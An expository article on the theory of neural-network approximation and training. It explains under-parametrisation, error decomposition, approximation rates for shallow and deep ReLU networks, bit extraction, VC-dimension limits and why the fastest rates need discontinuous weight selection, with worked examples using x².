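# Under-parametrised neural networks: what a network of fixed size can represent and what training finds

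## Two different questions about the same network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for values that make the function agree with some data. A network is under-parametrised when it has too few weights to agree exactly. Approximation theory studies how close such a network can come with the best possible weights. Optimisation theory studies whether an actual training procedure, starting from random weights, finds good ones. Both often start from the same network and the same measure of error, but a theorem from one usually can't complete an argument from the other, because the two theories make opposite assumptions about how many weights the network has.

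### One small network

The basic part is the neuron, or unit. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe it as a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant (the bias), fed through a fixed function (the activation). The activation here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: max(0, t). Put m units side by side, add up their outputs with a second set of weights, and the result is a network with one hidden layer. With a single input x it reads

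f(x) = b₀ + a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘx + bₘ).

The number m is the width. Each unit has an incoming weight w, a bias b and an outgoing weight a, so with b₀ the network has W = 3m + 1 adjustable numbers. From here on, "weights" means all of these, including the biases. With d inputs, the network has (d + 2)m + 1 weights.

As a function of x, each unit is flat on one side of a point, called its kink, and sloped on the other. The sum of the units is a bent line with at most m kinks, as DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) note in *Neural Network Approximation*.

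A network of eight units can approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1 to within 1/256, or about 0.004. Its kinks are at 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 7/8, with b₀ = 0, every w equal to 1, the first outgoing weight equal to 1/8 and the other seven equal to 1/4. The network's output starts with slope 1/8, steepens by 1/4 at each later kink, and equals x² at the nine points 0, 1/8, …, 1. Between neighbouring points it runs slightly above the curve. At distance u from the left-hand point the gap is u(1/8 − u), which is largest halfway along, at 1/(4 × 64) = 1/256. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) shows that joining 2^k + 1 equally spaced points of x² with straight lines leaves a maximum error of 2^(−2k−2), and k = 3 here.

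### Two losses

Those weights came from a pencil calculation. Training has to find them from n samples, each a pair of an input xᵢ and the correct output yᵢ. The training loss is the mean squared error on the samples: take the difference f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, square it, and average over all n. Gradient descent works out how fast this loss would change if each weight moved on its own (the list of these rates is the gradient) and then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

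new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

Then it repeats, often many thousands of times.

In the example, suppose the eight kinks stay fixed, b₀ and all outgoing weights start at zero, and the samples are the nine points above. The training loss starts at about 0.24. Its derivative is −0.5625 for the first outgoing weight and about −0.028 for the last, because only one sample, x = 1, lies to the right of the last kink. One step with step size 0.1 moves the first weight to 0.056 and the last to 0.003, although the last must end up twice as large as the first. Later steps correct this because, with the kinks fixed, the output depends linearly on the remaining weights, so the loss is bowl-shaped with one lowest point. When the kinks also move, as they do in ordinary training, the loss is no longer bowl-shaped, and a point where the gradient vanishes need not be the lowest.

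The training loss measures error only at the samples. The population loss is the same squared error averaged over the whole input distribution, which for inputs spread evenly over the interval is the integral of (f(x) − x²)² from 0 to 1. The two losses can differ greatly, even in this simple case. Here are three settings of the same eight-unit network. The first is the one above. The second has kinks at 0, 3/16, 7/16, 11/16 and 7/8, with outgoing weights 1/8, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and its other three units are switched off. The third is the first network lowered by 1/384.

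| Setting | Training loss, nine samples | Population loss | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinks at the samples | 0 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0039 |
| Kinks mostly between the samples | 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0117 |
| First setting, lowered by 1/384 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0026 |

Gradient descent stops at either of the first two settings because both have zero training loss, yet the largest error of the second is three times that of the first. The third setting misses every sample but has the lowest population loss of the three, by a factor of six.

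### Too few weights for what?

The eight-unit network has 25 weights and nine samples to fit, so it is over-parametrised relative to the samples. It is also under-parametrised relative to the target, because x² curves everywhere and no line with finitely many kinks can match it exactly. A claim about "under-parametrised networks" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says whether the comparison is with the samples or the target.

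The usual way to test whether a network can fit the samples is to count equations and unknowns. Each sample gives one equation, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and each weight is one unknown. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) describes two cases. With fewer unknowns than equations, there is generically no solution, meaning none except by coincidence. With more unknowns, there can be infinitely many solutions, and if the network is flexible enough, we expect them to form a surface of dimension W − n, which is 16 in the example.

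Comparing the number of weights with the number of samples is only a guide, though. A straight line meets the curve x² in at most two points. Eight kinks make at most nine straight pieces, so the eight-unit network can pass through at most 18 points of the curve. It therefore cannot fit 19 samples exactly, even though it has 25 weights. This is partly because some weights are redundant, since doubling a unit's w and b while halving its a doesn't change the output. Theorems about training assume far more weights than samples, which keeps them well away from this borderline.

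The question about the target is whether the network could reproduce the function exactly if it were given every value of it. A ReLU network can never exactly match a curved target, and it may also be unable to match one made only of straight pieces. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network, the student, to match a larger one, the teacher. A student with fewer hidden units than the teacher cannot match it perfectly. A student with at least as many can copy every teacher unit and set the outgoing weights of any extra units to zero, so its lowest possible loss is zero.

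The two senses coincide in the infinite-sample limit, where the number of samples grows without bound while the network stays fixed. The average over samples becomes an integral, and the training loss becomes the population loss. Gentile and Welper (2022), in *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d*, train on the integral directly and point out that any network of finite width is then under-parametrised. Fitting every sample would mean matching the target at every point of the interval.

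### Three sources of error

A trained network can be wrong because it is too small, because it had too little data, or because training stopped in the wrong place. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, organise a long review of the field around these three errors, and the bookkeeping is short enough to do here. Write P for the population loss and T for the training loss. Let f̂ be the network that training produced and f* the network of the same size with the lowest population loss. Then

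P(f̂) = P(f*) + [P(f̂) − T(f̂)] + [T(f̂) − T(f*)] + [T(f*) − P(f*)].

Everything on the right cancels except P(f̂), so this is always true. The first term, P(f*), is the approximation error: no choice of weights goes below it. The middle bracket is at most the optimisation error, the gap between the training loss that was reached and the lowest training loss that any weights give. The two outer brackets compare the two losses for one and the same network. They are the source of the estimation error, and Jiao and colleagues, who call it statistical error, bound each bracket by the largest such discrepancy over all networks of the given size. (If the outputs are noisy, one also subtracts the noise level, which no predictor can beat.)

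For x², all three errors can be calculated or bounded. The best straight line on a piece of length ℓ leaves an integrated squared error of ℓ⁵/180. Nine equal pieces would be ideal, so the approximation error of the eight-unit network is at least 1/(180 × 9⁴), or 8.5 × 10⁻⁷. The third row of the table gives an upper bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The exact fit in the first row has zero optimisation error and a population loss of 8.1 × 10⁻⁶, so at least five sixths of its loss is estimation error. The samples contained no noise, so this error comes from having only nine of them.

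A bigger network has a smaller approximation error, but it also allows a larger gap between the two losses. Computing time matters too. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a review of large-scale training algorithms, points out that, on a fixed time budget, optimising more accurately may require using fewer samples, which raises the estimation error, or a simpler family of functions, which raises the approximation error.

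### Whole classes of targets

Approximation theorems are seldom about one target. They cover every function in some class and bound the error for the worst member, so the definition of the class matters. Most of the classes bound derivatives. In Yarotsky's version, a function on the d-dimensional unit cube belongs to the class of smoothness s if its values and all its derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size. The function x²/2 qualifies for every s. The function |x − 1/2| has slopes of ±1 but a jump in its slope, so it qualifies for s = 1 and fails for s = 2. (Two ReLU units reproduce it exactly, as it happens. A class can contain easy members.)

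Later results use two variants. Hölder classes extend the definition to fractional s. For s between 0 and 1, the function's values at two inputs may differ by at most a constant times the s-th power of the distance between those inputs, so √x has smoothness 1/2. The Sobolev classes Hˢ measure derivatives by their mean square instead of their maximum size. Gentile and Welper use a closely related norm. They split the function into sine waves, multiply the size of each wave by its frequency to the power s, and add up the squares. A function then has a small norm only if its high-frequency part is small.

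No ReLU network of fixed size can bring the error to zero over any of these classes, which Yarotsky proves by counting. If each of N points spread over the cube can either have a narrow smooth bump or not, there are 2^N possible functions. All of them belong to the class if the bumps are low enough to keep their derivatives within bounds. If one architecture could approximate every one of these functions to within a third of the bump height, checking whether its output exceeds half the bump height at each point would recover all 2^N patterns. But a ReLU network with W weights can produce all the patterns on at most a constant times W² points. When N is larger than that, there is some function in the class that the network misses by at least a third of the bump height, whatever its weights. The error over the class is therefore positive for every W, and the number of weights must grow without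 limit as the permitted error shrinks. Approximation rates describe how fast it must grow.

The argument fails for some activations. In *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) build networks with d + 1 hidden units, for d of at least 2, that come within any tolerance of any continuous function on the cube. They also prove that d units are never enough. Their construction cuts the cube into small cells, rounds the target's value in each cell, and stores all the rounded values as digits of one integer. An activation designed for this purpose then reads off the right digit. The number of units stays fixed as the tolerance shrinks, but one weight needs more bits. For functions of Hölder smoothness α, with α at most 1, and a tolerance ε, the number of bits grows like ε^(−d/α) in the worst case. The network's output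 is piecewise constant, so the error never reaches zero for a continuous target that varies. Gradient descent is no use here either, because the output's slope is zero everywhere except at its jumps.

### Opposite demands

An approximation theorem is stronger when it needs fewer weights to reach a given error. The weights are usually constructed by hand, like the eight outgoing weights worked out above. Suh and Cheng (2024) observe in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning* that the statistical guarantees built on such constructions apply only to the global minimiser of the training loss. These guarantees assume zero optimisation error, which Suh and Cheng call a strong assumption for a non-convex loss.

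Most proofs that gradient descent works require an over-parametrised network. They use the neural tangent kernel to compare the network with a linear model around its random starting point, and the comparison holds only if the network has far more weights than it needs to fit every sample. Gentile and Welper describe this as "diametrically opposed" to approximation theory. Welper (2024), in *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks*, attributes the mismatch to how error is measured, since the training proofs concern zero error on a finite set of samples, while approximation theory concerns small error over the whole domain.

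For x², combining a training theorem with an approximation theorem does not show that training a network of fixed size reaches a low population loss. With nine samples, the training theorem guarantees that the training loss of a wide enough network goes to zero. But the first two rows of the table both have zero training loss, and their population losses differ by more than a factor of two, so something else must control the error between the samples. Adding samples would help, but the eight-unit network cannot fit 19 samples, so the theorem requires a wider one. The required width keeps growing with the number of samples, and no finite width is enough in the infinite-sample limit. The approximation theorem provides a good set of weights for eight units but gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find them.

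Suh and Cheng recount an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which image classifiers fitted noisy training data perfectly and still predicted reasonably well on new images. Jiao and colleagues note that estimation bounds based on the number of weights can become vacuous for networks large enough to do this, which is one reason theorists also use bounds based on the size of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory, treats over-parametrisation as a change of regime in which the classical meaning of complexity no longer holds. A key open problem it lists is how to connect generalisation with feature learning, in which the hidden units adapt to the target during training.

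Gentile and Welper measure spare weights against the error, because the infinite-sample limit has no finite number of samples to compare with. Their trained networks use more weights to reach a given error than the best-chosen network would need, and this surplus replaces the extra width used in the finite-sample proofs.

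## How small the error can be for a given number of weights

Counting surplus weights requires knowing how few weights the best-chosen network would need. The best-known theorem about neural networks, the universal approximation theorem, shows that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube as closely as desired. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved it in 1989. The theorem doesn't give the minimum number of weights. Li and Kutyniok, in *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, state it with the condition "given enough neurons", and how many are enough depends on the target function.

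The universal approximation theorem holds for one input because a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 changes very little over a short enough gap, so straight lines joining its values at closely spaced points stay close to it. Each point needs one unit. But sin(20x) needs about ten times as many points as sin(2x) for the same error, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. DeVore and colleagues add that polynomials and splines (functions glued together from polynomial pieces) are universal too, so universality doesn't set networks apart. The approximation rate is more informative. It is the exponent p in an error that falls like W^(−p), where W is the number of weights.

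Below, "error" means the largest gap between network and target anywhere on the cube, unless it is called root-mean-square error. The population loss is the square of the root-mean-square error, so if that error falls as a power of the number of weights, the loss falls with twice the exponent.

### Placing the kinks

With one input and one hidden layer, the network's output is a bent line, and the main choice is where it bends. Suppose the m kinks are 1/m apart whatever the target, and the line matches the target at each kink. If the target's slope is at most 1 in size (smoothness s = 1), the error is at most 1/(2m), which is rate 1. If its second derivative is at most 1 in size (s = 2), the error is at most 1/(8m²), which is rate 2. Smoothness beyond s = 2 doesn't improve the rate, because the pieces are straight. A straight piece of length ℓ differs from x² by at least ℓ²/8 somewhere, and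 m kinks leave at least one piece of length 1/(m + 1) or more, so no placement of the kinks brings the error for x² below 1/(8(m + 1)²).

Freely placed kinks help when a target changes fast in a small region. For example, √x is infinitely steep at 0. With equally spaced kinks, the worst error is on the first piece and equals 1/(4√m), which is 0.025 for 100 kinks. With kinks at (j/m)⁴ for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1, most of them near 0, the error stays below 1/(2m²), or 0.00005 for 100 kinks.

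The same idea works for the class of all functions whose rises and falls over the interval add up to at most 1. If the kinks are fixed in advance, some target in the class has a narrow bump of height 1/2 between two of them, and the network's error is at least 1/4 however large m is. If the kinks can depend on the target, we can cut the interval into m pieces that each contain an equal share of the target's total rise and fall. The target then varies by at most 1/m on each piece, so a straight line can approximate it there with an error of at most 1/m.

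### Many inputs

With d inputs, the unit cube can be divided into K^d small cubes of side 1/K. On each one, the target's Taylor polynomial of degree below s approximates it with an error of order K^(−s). Each small cube needs a fixed number of coefficients, so the number of weights W is proportional to K^d and the error falls like W^(−s/d).

For s = 1, Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, builds such a network by adding up spike-shaped functions centred on the grid points. The height of each spike is the target's value at that point. DeVore and colleagues report that a network with one hidden layer reaches the same rate in root-mean-square error for s up to (d + 3)/2, using sums of functions that each vary in a single direction.

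Because the exponent is divided by d, adding weights reduces the error more slowly when there are more inputs. Halving the error takes 2^(d/s) times as many weights, which for d = 100 and s = 2 is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality. A better grid doesn't remove it, because the number of separate bumps that fit into the cube grows at the same rate.

The rate need not worsen with dimension if the targets come from a smaller class. In the early 1990s Andrew Barron considered functions built from waves whose sizes, each multiplied by the wave's frequency, add up to at most 1. He proved that one hidden layer of m units can reach a root-mean-square error of order 1/√m for every such function, in any dimension. Each function in the class is an average of (infinitely many) single units of bounded size, so the mean of m units drawn at random from that average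 approximates the function with an error that shrinks like 1/√m. Since random draws achieve this error on average, some particular draw does at least as well. The dimension matters little for the same reason that the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Here are the numbers of weights for an error of 0.01, with all constant factors set to 1. The last column uses Barron's original rate, root-mean-square error and (d + 2)m weights.

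| Inputs d | Smoothness s = 1 | Smoothness s = 2 | Barron's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 100 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 120,000 |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁶ |

Barron's column makes approximation in high dimensions look slightly easier than it is because, as DeVore and colleagues warn, membership of the class becomes a much stronger condition as d grows. Some natural functions still have manageable error bounds. For the Gaussian bump exp(−|x|²/2), the weighted sum of wave sizes is about 0.8d, so the bound grows only in proportion to d.

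Random drawing also wastes units, since two units with nearly equal weights compute nearly the same function. In 1996 Yuly Makovoz used this fact to raise Barron's exponent from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(2d). For ReLU units and a closely related class of functions, Jonathan Siegel and Jinchao Xu later found the sharp exponent, 1/2 + 3/(2d). It equals 2 with one input, which matches the bent-line rate, and 0.515 with 100 inputs. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) gives optimal rates for activations of the form max(0, t)^k, both on classes of Barron's type and on Sobolev classes, where the exponent is s/d. For k = 2, two units reproduce x² exactly, one for positive x and one for negative x.

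### What depth adds

A deep network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into the next. ReLU networks gain a great deal from this on x². Let τ be the tent function, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On this interval it takes two units:

τ(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2).

Applying τ to its own output gives two tents side by side, a third application gives four, and j applications give 2^(j−1) tents. Write τⱼ for the result. Then

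x² ≈ x − τ₁(x)/4 − τ₂(x)/16 − … − τᵣ(x)/4^r.

The straight line x lies above x² by x(1 − x), a hump of height 1/4. Subtracting τ₁/4 leaves two humps a quarter as high, one on each half of the interval. Subtracting τ₂/16 splits each of those in the same way, and after r subtractions the largest remaining error is 4^(−r−1). At x = 0.3 the first three tent values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so the formula gives 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375, against a true value of 0.09. For r = 3 the formula gives the same bent line as the eight-unit network of the previous section.

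Each subtraction takes one layer of three units, two to compute the next tent and one to carry the running total. Ten layers, or 30 units, reach an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A single hidden layer needs more than 720 units to reach the same error, no matter where its kinks are.

Products can be built from squares, because uv = 2((u + v)/2)² − u²/2 − v²/2, and polynomials can be built from products. This is how ReLU networks exploit smoothness beyond s = 2. They need some depth to do so. Yang (2024), in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*, cites a lower bound on the error of a constant times m^(−2L) for any curved, twice-differentiable target, where m is the width and L the number of hidden layers. With L = 1 the bound is of order m^(−2).

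Not every smooth function allows exponential gains. A ReLU network with one input can have up to (m + 1)^L − 1 kinks, but a few weights determine all of them, so the network cannot represent most continuous piecewise linear functions with that many kinks. The sawtooth fits x² because the second derivative of x² is constant.

### Packing many coefficients into one weight

For a whole smoothness class, depth can still double the rate. Yarotsky first proved this, for s up to 1, using bit extraction, which Peter Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir had devised in 1998 for another purpose. Bit extraction stores many small pieces of information about the target as the digits of one weight, which the layers then extract one at a time.

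For d = 1, s = 1 and an error of 0.01, the ordinary approach puts a kink every 0.01 and uses about 100 weights, ignoring constant factors. Bit extraction, in the version DeVore and colleagues work out, handles the same case as follows.

1. Join the target's values at 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 with straight lines. This takes about ten weights. The remainder is zero at those 11 points and has slope at most 2.
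2. Walk along each of the ten intervals in ten steps of 0.01. The remainder changes by at most 0.02 per step. Keep a running total that goes up or down by exactly 0.02 each time, in whichever direction brings it closer to the remainder. It never strays by more than 0.02, and it returns to zero at the end of the interval.
3. Write the ten moves as binary digits, 1 for up and 0 for down, and store them as a single number. The moves up, down, up, up become 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875.
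4. Given an input x, compute which interval it lies in, how many steps along it is, and the number stored for that interval. Bent lines with steep ramps can do all of this.
5. Read the digits by doubling. Twice 0.6875 is 1.375, so the first digit is 1, and 0.375 remains. Twice that is 0.75, so the next digit is 0. Then come 1.5 (digit 1, with 0.5 left) and 1 (digit 1). Add up the moves as far as x's position, ignore the rest, and multiply by 0.02.

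Ten stored numbers of ten digits each replace about 100 ordinary weights. The network needs about ten rounds to read the digits, so its depth grows in proportion to the number of digits. For a general error ε, it needs about 1/√ε stored numbers with about 1/√ε digits each. The error therefore falls like W^(−2) instead of W^(−1), where W is the number of weights.

However, the constants matter. The network of DeVore and colleagues has width 11 and, for k stored numbers, 16k + 2 layers and an error of at most 6/k². For k = 10 that means 162 layers, roughly 21,000 weights (many of them zero) and an error of 0.06. A network with one hidden layer of nine units reaches the same error. The deep network needs fewer weights only for errors below about 10⁻⁷. At that error, each stored number has to hold more than 8,000 digits, compared with 24 for a standard 32-bit number. DeVore and colleagues say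 their construction is probably not the most economical, but a better constant would not remove the need for long numbers.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, extend the method to every s > 0 by packing Taylor coefficients. To reach error ε, they divide the cube into about ε^(−d/s) patches of side about ε^(1/s). Storing the coefficients separately would take about that many weights and give the ordinary rate s/d. But neighbouring patches have similar Taylor polynomials, so given the coefficients on one patch, those on the next can take only a bounded number of values at the necessary precision. Each patch therefore needs only a bounded number of digits.

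The patches can be grouped into A blocks of B patches each, with one stored number per block. Storing the numbers takes about A weights. Reading them takes about B layers, each with its own weights, which adds about B more. Since A times B must equal ε^(−d/s), the sum A + B is smallest when both are about ε^(−d/(2s)). Solving for the error ε gives the rate 2s/d. Longer numbers don't help beyond this point, because reading them then takes more weights than storing them.

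The doubled rate reduces the number of weights needed, but not the amount of information they must hold. Siegel (2024), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, compares this rate with metric entropy, which measures how accurately N binary digits can describe any member of a class. For these classes the smallest possible error scales like N^(−s/d), whatever the method. In the example, the target takes about 100 digits either way. If each weight has a fixed precision, the number of weights again has to grow like ε^(−d/s).

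### The VC dimension sets the ceiling

The bump-counting argument of the previous section also explains why the exponent in the rate can't exceed 2s/d. It relied on a bound of order W² on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a ReLU network with W weights, which is the largest number of points at which the network can produce every pattern of high and low outputs. A bump of height ε needs a width of about ε^(1/s) to keep its derivatives within bounds, so about ε^(−d/s) bumps fit side by side into the cube. W² must be at least of that order, so ε can't fall faster than W^(−2s/d).

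The square comes from depth. At a fixed input, the output is a polynomial in the weights as long as no unit switches on or off, and polynomials in W variables can produce only a limited number of sign patterns at N points. Counting layer by layer gives a limit of very roughly N^(WL) patterns for L layers. A network that can produce all 2^N sign patterns must therefore have N at most of order WL log W. Yarotsky takes the precise version of this bound from work by Bartlett and colleagues. With a fixed number of layers, the bound allows a rate hardly better than the ordinary s/d.

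Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk combine these facts into a phase diagram of the possible rates:

| Approximation rate p | Depth | Weights as the target varies |
|---|---|---|
| s/d | about log W layers are enough | can change continuously |
| between s/d and 2s/d, including 2s/d | about W^(pd/s − 1) layers | must jump |
| above 2s/d | impossible for ReLU networks | |

Networks that reach the best rate have depth proportional to W, so they are very deep and narrow. The same fully connected architecture, with layers of width 2d + 10, comes within a logarithmic factor of that rate for every s. Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke had already shown that d + 1 is the smallest width at which deep ReLU networks can approximate every continuous function.

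The upper limit on the rate is the same for every activation made of finitely many polynomial pieces. For the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk could rule out only rates above 4s/d. If the network uses a periodic activation alongside ReLU, the error falls at least as fast as exp(−c√W) for some constant c, and a single weight holds all the information about the target. The specially designed activation of Cheng and colleagues gets around the limit in the same way.

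### Sharper bounds since 2022

DeVore and colleagues left two gaps. The known upper and lower bounds differed by logarithms for s above 1, and the VC argument applied only to the maximum error, whereas training minimises the mean squared error. Siegel closed the second gap. He proved that networks of width 25d + 31 reach the rate 2s/d in root-mean-square and other standard average errors, even when the targets' derivatives are bounded only on average. He also extended the lower bound to these errors. Such targets can have a few sharp features in unpredictable places, so his networks store long lists of numbers that are mostly zero.

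Yang let the width m and depth L grow together and obtained an error of order (mL)^(−2s/d). A fully connected network has about W = m²L weights, so the error is of order W^(−s/d) when only the width grows and W^(−2s/d) when only the depth grows.

Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, removed the remaining logarithms. For every s and d, he proved that the smallest possible worst-case error is, up to constants,

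(m² L² log m)^(−s/d),

with weights of bounded size, and that weights growing like a power of the width do no better. The improvement comes from storing differences. Take x² at spacing 0.1, where s = 2 calls for an accuracy of about 0.01. In units of 0.01 the values are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, and storing each one separately means choosing among about a hundred possibilities. The first differences are 1, 3, 5, 7, and the second differences are all 2. For any target with a bounded second derivative, the second differences stay small at every spacing, so one digit from a fixed range is enough for each. Two rounds of running sums recover the values. Earlier constructions that treated the coefficients as unrelated numbers paid a logarithmic factor for them.

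Some of those constructions also needed enormous weights. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) describes a series of decoders whose weights grow exponentially with depth because of how they test the leading digit. In binary, 0.0111 and 0.1000 are neighbours with different first digits. With k digits, such neighbours are only 2^(−k) apart, so the ramp that separates them must have a slope of at least 2^k. Nagler avoids this by writing the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, a method he credits to Ou and colleagues. Numbers whose first digit is 0 are then at most 1/6, and those whose first digit is 1 are at least 1/3, so a ramp of slope 6 separates them however many digits follow. The number must still be stored with all its digits. For very deep networks, it remains open whether weights of unlimited size could improve on Nagler's rate.

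In *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations*, Li and Yang (2026) bound the error in both value and slope when the size of the weights is limited. They set a limit B on the path norm, which multiplies the sizes of the weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. For one hidden layer of m units and s below (d + 3)/2, their bound is the larger of m^(−(s−1)/d) and B^(−(s−1)/((d+3)/2−s)). With d = 5 and s = 2, these are m^(−1/5) and B^(−1/2), so halving both terms takes 32 times as many units and a limit four times as large.

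### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All these upper bounds use weights constructed from complete knowledge of the target (its values on a grid, its Taylor coefficients, or the signs of a remainder at every step), like the hand-set weights of the eight-unit network. The theorems prove that such weights exist, but none of them implies that gradient descent reaches them.

Barron's rate comes closest to having a method for constructing the network. DeVore and colleagues point to a greedy algorithm that reaches the rate 1/2 by adding one unit at a time, choosing the unit that best matches the remaining error, and readjusting the outgoing weights. But choosing each unit requires searching over every direction and bias in d dimensions, which is hard when d is large.

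Training is even less likely to reach the doubled rate. DeVore and colleagues expect the right weights to be very difficult to find by numerical search, and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect the same of the usual gradient-based methods. In the worked example, suppose one interval's moves are 0111110000, and the target changes so that every move should be reversed, to 1000001111. As binary fractions the two numbers differ by only 0.03, but the network's output at the sixth step changes from 0.08 to −0.08, a change sixteen times the intended error. With 100 digits per weight, the corresponding reversal changes the weight by only about 10⁻¹⁵, so a gradient step of any ordinary size would scramble nearly all the stored moves.

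## Why the fastest rates need weights that jump

A second weakness of bit extraction is that a tiny change in the target can force a large change in a stored number. In the worked example, suppose the target is zero except for a very slight bulge above zero between 0 and 0.1. The ten moves on that interval alternate, starting with up, so the stored number is 0.1010101010 in binary, or about 2/3. If the bulge is slightly below zero instead, the moves start with down, and the number is 0.0101010101, or about 1/3. The number jumps by about 1/3 however slight the bulge is. It can't change gradually from one value to the other, because it would pass through 1/2, which stands for one move up and nine down. Those moves take the output to −0.16 at the end of the interval, where the target is zero.

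In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that a method whose weights change continuously with the target can't beat the ordinary rate s/d over a smoothness class, so any faster method must have weights that jump.

### Two maps

*Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (Cohen, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) describes any approximation with W numbers as two maps. The first takes a target function to W numbers, and the second takes those numbers to an approximating function. For a neural network, the first map is the procedure that picks the weights, such as construction by hand or training, and the architecture determines the second.

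Without some condition on these maps, one weight is enough to approximate any class. In an example from DeVore and colleagues, a curve passes through finitely many functions, chosen so that every member of the class is within ε of one of them. A single weight t, running from 0 to 1, gives the position on the curve, so for each member some value of t gives an error of at most ε. The number of weights therefore doesn't measure how hard a class is to approximate unless the maps are also restricted.

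On such a curve, t cannot be set precisely enough to pick out a given function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ functions that start at 0 and have slope +1 or −1 on each of 100 steps of length 0.01. All have smoothness s = 1, and any two differ by at least 0.02 somewhere. A curve that comes within 0.005 of every one must be more than 10²⁸ long, so on average the output changes 10²⁸ times as fast as t. A 64-bit number has at most 2⁶⁴ values, far too few to give each function its own value of t.

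### Opposite targets with the same weights

The 1989 theorem requires the first map to be continuous but places no condition on the second. Then, for every W, the method's error on some function in the smoothness class is at least a constant times W^(−s/d).

Siegel (2024) gives a short proof in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*. The idea is to find two opposite targets, f and −f, that receive the same weights. The output is then the same for both, so the error on at least one of them is at least the size of f.

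With one weight, such a pair is easy to find. Take two bumps side by side and mix them in the proportions cos θ and sin θ. As θ goes halfway round the circle, f turns into −f. The weight for f minus the weight for −f changes sign on the way, and since it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere. For W weights the proof uses W + 1 bumps, and the Borsuk–Ulam theorem replaces the change of sign. It guarantees that any continuous map from the W-dimensional sphere to W numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. (In its popular form, two opposite points on the Earth always have the same temperature and pressure.)

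For one input and s = 1, the bumps can be triangles with base 1/(W + 1) and height 1/(2(W + 1)). If we scale every mixture so that its largest bump has full height, the error is at least 1/(2(W + 1)), or 0.00495 for W = 100. The continuous method of joining 100 equally spaced values of the target with straight lines has an error of at most 0.00505. With d inputs, W + 1 bumps can be only about W^(−s/d) high, by the same count as in the VC argument.

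This argument is too weak for the root-mean-square error, because the mixture may have only one bump at full height, and then the average error is small. For targets whose derivatives have a limited maximum size, the older method gave a lower bound on the root-mean-square error that was too small by a factor of about √W. Siegel closed the gap by using more than 2W bumps and a sphere of mixtures in which at most W bumps are below full height. At least half of the bumps then have full height, and the bound is again of order W^(−s/d).

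Even a smaller gain than that of bit extraction requires weights that jump. *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2017) studies networks of width 5 with one input and s = 1. If the weights depend continuously on the target, the error can't fall faster than 1/L, where L is the depth. Yarotsky's construction reaches 1/(L ln L) by storing a small library of piecewise-linear shapes and connecting each short interval to a shape that fits the target there. The network doesn't have to decode long numbers, but its connections switch abruptly when the target changes enough to need a different shape.

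The best weights can also jump as the target changes, and Yarotsky credits Paul Kainen and colleagues with a proof that they generally do, even with one hidden layer. Suppose the target has two narrow bumps, far apart, and the network has just enough units to fit one. The best network fits the larger bump. If the left bump starts out larger and slowly shrinks, the best weights switch abruptly to fitting the right bump once the left one becomes smaller.

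### Steep maps and finite precision

A continuous map can still be extremely steep, so Cohen and colleagues also study methods in which both maps are Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most γ times as much as the input, for some fixed γ. They prove that the error of such a stable method essentially can't fall faster than the best error possible with W binary digits. They also prove a converse for root-mean-square error, that a stable method using 26n numbers, with γ = 2, can achieve at most three times the best error possible with n binary digits. The proof takes 2ⁿ functions that cover the class and places them in a space of 26n dimensions without changing the distance between any two by more than a factor of two. This shows only that some such pair of maps exists. How well ReLU networks can do under the same condition is an open problem except in special cases, according to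 DeVore and colleagues.

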